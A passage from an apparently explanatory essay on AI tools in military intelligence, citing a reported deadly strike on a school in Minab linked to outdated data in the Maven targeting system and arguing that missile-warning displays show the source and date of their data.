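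Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of where it came from. On that view, the missing safeguard was a record of the claim's source. An explanation of the chatbot's reasoning might have helped, but a reader who could see that the claim rested on a chatbot's reading of a document could have checked the document.

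Out-of-date data seems to have caused a far worse error on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. An American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and, by Agahi's figures, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Keating describes outdated data in the Maven targeting system as the likely cause. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings.

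Bloomberg reported in September that Palantir had changed Maven after the strike. According to Keating's summary, the software now reviews the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. It is unclear what that review involves. It could reveal that a building had become a school if it compared the file with a recent satellite image, but not if it only reread the old file. There is also no public information on how often the new review has stopped a strike, or whether it would have stopped this one.

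Both cases apply only partly to missile warning, because a warning crew mostly handles measurements that are seconds old. But the crew's software also relies on information that goes out of date, such as lists of missile fields, known rocket types and scheduled launches. In the weather-satellite example, the network raised the alarm because its launch-site data did not include a new civilian launch pad. If the screen showed the date of that data, the officer could read it in a second and, if it was earlier than the pad's opening, would know what to check next.
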